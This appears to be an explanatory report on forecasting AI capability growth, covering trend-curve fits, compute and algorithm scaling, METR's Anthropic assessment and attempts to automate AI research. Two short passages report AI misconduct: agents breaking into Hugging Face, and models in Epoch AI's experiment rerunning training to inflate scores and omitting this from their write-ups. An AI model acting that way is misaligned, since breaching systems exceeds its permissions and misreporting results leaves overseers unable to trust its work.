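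| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon |
| Base and reasoning, flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes | Predicted success on each task |
| Base and reasoning, exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Predicted success on each task |

The single logistic curve has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is also the only one fitted by minimising that error. The exponential version of the two-part model could have matched METR's score, because it becomes a plain exponential like METR's when γ2 is close to zero. Its error was eight times as large because the researchers fitted it to a different target, so the errors in the table reflect the fitting methods as much as the curves.

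Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including that they scored every curve on the same models they had fitted it to, had few models, and used two-part curves with more parameters than METR's. They call the comparison unfair because the curves were fitted to different targets, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Even so, they made their title firmer. The February title was a question about whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially, while the version for a 2026 machine-learning conference is called *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

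### Why minutes and logarithms give different winners

In this invented example, the exponential triples every year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 200 minutes, a k of 3 a year and an inflection point in year 5.

| Year | Actual horizon (minutes) | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 27 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 95 | 81 | 100 |
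| 6 | 190 | 243 | 191 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the logistic curve fits much better than the exponential, with a root-mean-square error of 6 minutes compared with 23. More than 90% of the exponential's squared error comes from the newest model, whose horizon it overestimates by 53 minutes. The logistic curve gives the oldest model a horizon of less than a tenth of a second instead of a minute, but that is an error of only one minute.

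The exponential outperforms the logistic curve by even more when errors are measured in logarithms. Errors then depend on the ratio between the predicted and actual horizons, so predicting twice the right value counts the same for a model with a one-minute horizon as for one with a three-hour horizon. The exponential is typically off by a factor of 1.2 and the logistic curve by a factor of about 36.

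Logarithms suit these data better, because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with the horizon. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, while an error of a few minutes would be enormous for GPT-2. Recent models may still deserve more weight, because if growth has changed, old models would be a poor guide to next year. A forecaster can account for this by leaving out the old models and still measuring errors in logarithms.

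### Testing the curves on later models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a stricter comparison, published in April, in which each curve had to predict models that had played no part in fitting it. Epoch AI used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools

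The paper tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early AI models and scored the predictions at several horizons, mainly the following six months. It then added the next observation and repeated this until the data ran out. It also tested whether the ranking of the curves depended on any one AI model by leaving out individual observations.

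Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. On the other three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI measured the time horizon in logarithms, so a slope two to three times as steep means the doubling time is a third to a half as long.

Two straight lines describe growth that sped up once and then continued at a steady rate. The data cannot distinguish this from growth that keeps speeding up. Several curves that steepen continuously also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate.

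A forecaster in early 2024 could not have used the test's winning curve, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit its second line to. The curve's success is therefore good evidence about what happened, but not that anyone could have predicted it. The test also did not directly assess Ge and colleagues' proposal, because Epoch AI left the logistic curve out of its eight candidates. However, one candidate could bend downwards at a break, so it would probably have shown a large slowdown.

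### Tasks that are easy to check

Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration mainly cover programming and mathematics. These subjects suit reinforcement learning, which has to score a huge number of attempts, because a program can check whether code passes its tests or a calculation gives the right number. It is much harder to check automatically whether a business plan is good or a legal judgment is fair, so progress on those tasks may not have sped up as much.

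WeirdML shows that being easy to check is not enough to make progress on a task speed up. A program also scores WeirdML's tasks, yet a single straight line fitted the results best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for WeirdML's restricted conditions, which allow few attempts and no tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the rate of progress.

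Evidence from ordinary work also suggests that progress is uneven. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete inside AI companies. He finds that the length of task AI can complete with 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a reason to doubt that benchmark growth rates apply to all kinds of work, but it isn't evidence of a plateau, because the task length on OpenAI's internal work still grew.

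### How the February forecast turned out

The single logistic curve failed almost immediately. It reaches half its ceiling on 6 June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve is typically within 5 minutes of the data, so its ceiling must be below about five hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four days before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper.

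METR's original exponential was also too low. Doubling GPT-5's time horizon every seven months gives only about 4 hours for February 2026, a third of the estimate for Opus 4.6. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, so horizons from before and after are not strictly comparable, and the interval for Opus 4.6 extends down to about 5 hours. Still, a slowdown would have made the forecast too high. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used METR's data file from October 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days, or a little over four months.

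The two-part model is harder to judge, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Its forecast for February was therefore also too low, but that error doesn't settle whether the predicted plateau will happen. In the model, after the reasoning curve reaches its inflection point in June 2026, each of the two parts can at most double, so the horizon can at most quadruple. If the horizon is about 6 hours in June, as METR's seven-month trend implies, it can never exceed about 25 hours. METR's older tasks cannot test that limit, because METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

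Other measurements from after July show no plateau. On METR's extended task set from November 2026, models kept improving at work that a program can check. Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the AECI, now includes three unreleased models, which The Indian Express reports finished training between July and October. With those models included, the index has been rising faster than before. Growth had not begun to level off on the schedule the two-part model predicted, though neither result rules out a later plateau.

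### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a recent speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 people at the company. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

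The main public evidence is the AECI, which METR estimates has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable alternatives to METR's analysis choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

A trend based on so few models is sensitive to where the analyst places the break. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own estimates from when it announced Mythos Preview, its largest model at the time, in April 2026:

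| Where the new trend starts | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Both rows use the same scores. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the older trend, but the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about 1 point above it, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in the online discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The fourfold speed-up therefore came mostly from one unusually strong model. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) refitted METR's later data and found that a one-time jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fit well.

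METR guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, a much larger effect than the index shows. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

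A rival explanation gives AI research assistants a much smaller role. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by comparing companies on Epoch AI's public index. Each company's growth rate roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. The writer asks whether Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

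The 1.4 figure for all developers fits this explanation. The industry's leading edge sped up during 2024, partway through METR's baseline period, so the baseline already includes some of the faster growth. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR also gives other possible explanations, namely that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic was catching up, its growth should settle at the new rate, whereas if AI is speeding up the research, growth should get faster still as the models improve.

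### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic the right to redact non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public can see the index scores and METR's conclusions, but much less about how Anthropic achieved the gains. METR had access to separate records of progress in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Those records would help show which technique is now driving growth.

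Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it is not confident in the finding. Outside forecasters cannot check the finding because the analysis is redacted.

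Even the full evidence would not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports disagreement within METR's team. dprkay quotes a passage from the report in which one Anthropic researcher favors a cause other than AI, but the cause is redacted.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His reason is understandable, but the public still has to take the central estimate partly on trust.

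METR says its estimate could be too high because the AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. It says the estimate could also be too low if some growth rates have risen further in recent months. The evidence supports a speed-up at Anthropic much more strongly than it supports the exact figure of two.

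### From pretraining to reasoning

The clearest evidence that reasoning took over growth comes from models with almost equal pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared index scores with pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models are:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
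|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o is a conventional language model, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models. The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in pretraining loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern, with scores rising from 130 to 133 and then 140 at nearly identical losses.

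Better pretraining still helped. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o without comparable reasoning training, though OpenAI got a larger gain from reasoning. In terms of the two-part model, reasoning multiplied what the base could do, and the base kept improving slowly.

Progress in pretraining has since sped up. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The faster trend covers less than a year and a single company, and it measures predictions of code rather than text in general. But it is strong evidence against the idea that pretraining reached its ceiling in 2024. A forecaster who had fitted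 an S-curve to the first three years of these losses would probably have predicted little further progress just before the fastest improvement on record.

Reasoning therefore only partly replaced pretraining as the source of growth. It supplied most of the growth for a time while pretraining improved slowly, and then pretraining picked up again. "Reasoning" is also a loose label for several changes. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and they used more compute for each answer. The index scores do not show how much each change contributed.

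Some of this growth may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online analysis, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. While reinforcement learning used only a small part of the compute budget, companies could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The faster fall in pretraining loss and AI assistance with research could both help growth continue after that.

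A forecaster cannot tell from a good fit to past scores whether another technique will follow. Suppose we multiply Ge and colleagues' two-part curve by a third factor, 1 + 10σ(4(t − 2028)), where t is the date in years and σ is the logistic function. This factor represents a technique that eventually makes horizons 11 times as long and has its inflection point at the start of 2028. It would have raised the horizon by only 0.2% in November 2025, when their data end. The curves with and without this factor would fit all 15 models equally well but differ by a factor of 11 by 2030.

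A straight line fitted the index scores of models released before September 2024 well, but it also gave no sign that reasoning models were about to arrive or that they would make progress two to three times as fast. People who knew about OpenAI's unreleased work had useful evidence that was not in those scores.

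## How long can the inputs to AI progress keep growing?

Forecasters can partly predict the inputs to AI progress, although they cannot use past scores to identify techniques that nobody has invented. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, and companies tell investors how much they expect to spend. The main inputs are compute for training, compute for answering queries, data and better algorithms. To make an input-based forecast, forecasters project each input separately, then estimate how much capability the inputs will produce together.

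### Effective compute

An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute is worth as much as three times as many chips. Effective compute puts both kinds of progress on one scale:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Multiplying the first two gives 3.75-fold annual growth in physical compute, close to the 4-fold annual growth in compute used for the largest training runs over the past decade. Multiplying all three gives 11.25-fold annual growth, which they round down to 10-fold.

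If growth in physical compute halved on a logarithmic scale, it would fall from 3.75-fold to 1.94-fold, the square root of 3.75. The table shows how this would affect METR's time horizon, assuming that the horizon starts at two hours, had been doubling every seven months, and rises as a fixed power of effective compute.

| Case | Physical compute, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Horizon doubles every | Horizon after five years |
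|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.75× | 3× | 11.3× | 7 months | 760 hours |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms unaffected | 1.94× | 3× | 5.8× | 9.6 months | 150 hours |
| Compute growth halves, and so does algorithmic growth | 1.94× | 1.73× | 3.4× | 14 months | 39 hours |

A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon passes one month within five years only if compute growth doesn't slow.

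Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue for the last row, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. They use a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The constant λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That ratio is constant only if

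growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency therefore also grows half as fast, after a delay of some months.

To check the link between compute and time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. Part of that flattening disappeared after adjusting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

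Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, that horizon arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining growth has to happen after the slowdown.

The weak point in linking time horizon to compute is that both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, so anything else that grew steadily in those years, such as the number of researchers, would have fitted equally well. If METR is right that extra compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, capability growth can also change a lot without a matching change in compute growth.

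### Money, power, chips and text

The growth rates for compute and algorithms in this table come from Genewein and colleagues, who draw on several studies.

| Input | Recent growth per year | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | About 4× | Money, power, chips |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 3–6× | New ideas, and compute to test them |
| Compute for answering | Price of a fixed benchmark score falls 5–13× | Money, and competition with training for chips |
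| Text for pretraining | About 2×, if compute grows 4× | The stock of human-written text |
| Tasks for reinforcement learning | Unknown | Tasks of the right difficulty with reliable scoring |

Money may become the tightest limit on training compute. A company that spends $10 billion a year on compute and raises that 2.5-fold every year would be spending almost $1 trillion a year after five years and $15 trillion after eight, about half of current US GDP. If spending stopped growing but algorithmic progress didn't slow, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still raise effective compute about 4.5-fold a year, based on the DeepMind figures.

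Physical limits seem to leave room for growth until about 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) found that power was the tightest limit, followed by chips, whose production is held back by advanced packaging and high-speed memory. It estimated that by 2030 a company could carry out a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, roughly enough to sustain 4-fold yearly growth. In a 2025 study with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI expected the largest training run of 2030 to draw 4–16 gigawatts, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce.

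Text could run short earlier. The usual rule is to increase model size and training data in equal proportion, so four times the compute requires about twice the text. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A developer that started with 36 trillion and doubled the amount every year would reach 300 trillion in about three years. But developers can train on more than this stock by reusing text or having models generate more. Genewein and colleagues think that data from a model's own interactions, in simulations and the real world, may replace scarce text fairly smoothly.

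The compute available for answering can grow even if nobody buys more chips. If costs fall 4-fold each year, which is a conservative rate, work that takes $1 billion of compute today would take about $250,000 in six years. This helps most with tasks that today's models can already do, but only at great expense. If harder tasks require much larger models, running those models could use up the savings.

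Demand for this compute can grow quickly. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### How far can reinforcement learning scale?

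Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of text. In a common method, the model attempts each task several times, and training favours whatever distinguished the better attempts from the worse ones. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. A model with a 1% chance of success that makes 16 attempts has an 85% chance of failing them all. As models improve, developers therefore need new, harder tasks that the models can still sometimes solve, each with a reliable way to score the answer.

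Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study what happens as developers add compute. They fitted this curve to the success rate on problems held out of training:

success rate = R0 + (L − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R0 is the rate before reinforcement learning, C is compute, L is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The formula gives a logistic curve when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. When fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, the curve predicted the second half well.

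The ceiling on the model's success rate depended on the training method. Some changes raised the ceiling, while others only let the model approach it with less compute. A method that raises the ceiling can therefore start a new S-curve when the old one flattens. However, the success rate was measured on a particular kind of problem, so like any benchmark score it can level off while the model keeps improving on harder problems.

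Developers can also get more training information from each task. Standard reinforcement learning on code or mathematics reduces each attempt to a single score, so it's hard to tell which part of a long attempt caused a failure. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which also uses written feedback such as error messages. The model processes its attempt again with the feedback included, and training moves its original behaviour towards what it would have done with that information.

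Companies may choose to slow down before they reach any of these limits. In 2026, OpenAI paused some reinforcement-learning work while it strengthened security and monitoring, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Why the inputs are hard to separate

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured progress in algorithms depends on compute. Forecasters who multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency therefore may not be able to project each on its own.

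Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the source of that gain by removing individual improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older type of neural network, while multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7 times.

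The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, the design behind current language models, and it grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level, which takes more compute. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Transformers and a later correction to how developers balance model size and data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

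If a company had switched to transformers in 2017 and invented nothing afterwards, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would still have risen every year because it was training larger models, but its efficiency relative to the 2017 transformer would not have risen. A forecaster who projects that algorithmic efficiency will triple every year after compute stops growing may therefore be projecting gains that require more compute.

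The exact split is uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thousands of times fewer than leading models have. The work also covers only pretraining up to 2023, before reasoning models. By contrast, Genewein and colleagues attribute efficiency gains mostly to many small improvements that add up. If they are right, a slowdown in compute growth should hurt algorithmic progress less.

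Inputs can also replace one another. A reasoning model uses more compute while answering to get results that might otherwise require a larger training run, and a company short of text can use compute to generate more. A forecast that assumes progress stops as soon as one input runs out will therefore often be too low. But most of these replacements use more compute, so they make a shortage of compute more serious.

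*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) bases its forecast on what intelligence requires instead of on recent growth. The human brain shows that about 10^15 operations a second, and about 10^24 over 30 years of learning, are enough for any task people can do. AI companies already have that much compute, so what they lack is an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that finding one could take any amount of compute up to 10^45 operations, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If the world has used about 10^30 so far and that total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the search will cover 3 of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more compute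 to train models and to generate answers.

The calculation is useful because it makes its assumptions explicit, but its result depends heavily on the upper limit. That limit is based on the most computation evolution could physically have performed, which is weak evidence of how hard the search is for engineers.

### When can AI research sustain itself?

If AI does AI research, one of the outputs becomes an input. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a version of the ideas model in which research depends on labour and AI supplies all of it. The amount of labour is then physical compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of AI, A, which gives:

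dA/dt ∝ C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

If physical compute stays fixed, how efficiency grows depends on the exponent 1 + λ − β. When λ equals β, the exponent is 1 and efficiency grows exponentially. When λ is larger, the growth rate keeps rising because the extra research from better AI more than compensates for ideas getting harder to find. When λ is smaller, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before.

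Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the tenth doubling takes 3.4 months. Efficiency would become infinite in under eight years. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, the exponent is 0.8 and the tenth doubling takes three and a half years.

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal if physical compute keeps growing. In the second case, the growth rate of A settles at λ/(β − λ) = 2 times that of compute. If AI's efficiency added nothing to research labour, it would settle at λ/β = 2/3 times that of compute. The feedback makes algorithmic progress three times as fast, but that progress still stops accelerating and depends on a growing supply of chips.

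Ord argues that even a strong feedback loop is eventually limited by its generation time, the time it takes to build an improved AI and put it to work. If that always takes at least three months, there can be no more than four generations a year, and efficiency cannot become infinite at a finite date, however large each improvement is. He also points out that the equation describes AI becoming cheaper to run, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve AI becoming more intelligent.

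Estimates of λ and β disagree. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown, which suggests that λ is larger than β. But the compute those researchers used also grew enormously, so some of the improvement should be attributed to the experiments they ran with it.

Whitfill and colleagues consider a model in which research needs both labour and experiments, and labour contributes a fraction α of the combined effect. If AI supplies the labour and compute is fixed, the condition for self-sustaining growth becomes αλ > β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, α has to exceed two-thirds. In their main model, experiments are the only bottleneck and α is zero, so AI researchers cannot make growth self-sustaining. The disagreement is largely about how much a company could discover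 with unlimited researchers and the chips it already has.

### A forecast for 2027, and an argument that the loop is too weak

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of this feedback. Its August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The simplest method extrapolates how many times faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a factor of 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and set the required factor at 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

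The forecast date depends heavily on the starting point. Kokotajlo treated a METR study's 1.04-fold speed-up as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from that figure, the same calculation takes almost nine doublings and gives 2030. Using all their methods, the three forecasters had median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

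Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They took this assessment to mean that AI assistance was already making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as an AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

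| Method | Estimated arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Rising research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
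| Toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming a self-sustaining software loop | During 2027 |
| Trend in staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If Anthropic's recent progress is unusual, or if METR misjudged the cause, several of the dates will be wrong together. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

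In a September 2026 essay, Naam argued that the feedback loop would have to be about 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to take over more and more research, but with diminishing returns at every step. He also doubts that AI is close to working alone. On OpenAI's internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas an extrapolation from benchmarks put that task length at about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

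Running more copies may not help much either. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that parallel agents solve many problems faster but help much less with solving harder ones. In Ord's equation, this would mean a small λ. Naam acknowledges that the data are limited and that a breakthrough in how agents divide up problems could change his conclusion.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The straight-line extrapolation reaches a superhuman researcher in 2027 without any further acceleration from AI, so the date could be right even if the loop is as weak as Naam thinks. A weak loop would matter more afterwards, when the AI Futures Project expects automated research to produce much faster progress. Naam's figures on real research tasks challenge the date more directly, but they date from July, before the newest models, and his estimate of the loop's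 strength predates METR's report.

### Can AI invent the next technique?

Agents can already do a large amount of research work without producing the kind of idea that starts a new S-curve. OpenAI's researchers now give agents longer and more complex tasks than they did in January 2026, and the agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. But Help Net Security reports that the agents still rarely do high-level planning.

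In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI directly tested whether two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could invent a new method for the training that follows pretraining. It compared their results with SDPO, a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

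Neither model found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, but its technique made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results at similar training times and excluded gains that the task's rules didn't allow, the figure fell to 15%, which seems to have come from copying known methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

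Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own reruns. This matters for the feedback loop because people have to check such work before anyone can build on it, which takes up some of the time automation saves.

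The models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the published result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

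An experiment with one target technique cannot show how often AI will make discoveries. This one also had a small computing budget of a few thousand dollars per model, about what one of OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents spends in a day. A company could run many such attempts at once and keep only the best, if it could reliably tell which results were real.

Other evidence suggests that agents struggle with the open-ended parts of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases its conclusion on two case studies, and adds that the benchmarks where agents are making progress cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results. A much larger study followed 936 agents for 12 weeks as they chose their own hypotheses within broad themes, ran experiments and criticised each other's work. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel'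 than human work*, reviewers who did not know which papers came from AI rated the agents' studies as more rigorous than comparable human ones. But only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

Even 20% of 936 is about 190 studies in three months. If a few of those ideas were important, agents could speed up the search for a successor despite being less original on average. But the study rated novelty and significance from the papers and did not test whether any of the new methods improved a leading model. Epoch AI did measure improvement in its experiment, and plans to repeat the test with other techniques and newer models.

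## Does the use of AI grow in step with capability?

Even if AI never invents the next technique, people could get far more work out of existing models. Nobody counts the useful output of AI, such as working code and translated documents, across the whole market, so forecasters rely on four proxies: the amount of text models process, the number of tasks they complete, the number of people who use them and the amount customers pay.

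These measures can grow at very different rates, even within one company. Google's model APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to its models, now process 32 billion tokens a minute, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. That is about four times as many as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026). Over the same year, Google's cloud revenue roughly doubled. Monthly users of its Gemini app rose by about half, from 650 million to 1 billion, based on figures from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The three figures cover different customers, and cloud revenue includes much besides the use of AI models.

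Each measure also has a flaw. A token count rises when a model writes out longer reasoning, even if it answers the same number of questions. In a user count, someone who asks one question a month counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. A count of completed tasks comes closest to measuring the service, but companies rarely publish one, and a task can be a one-line correction or a week's work.

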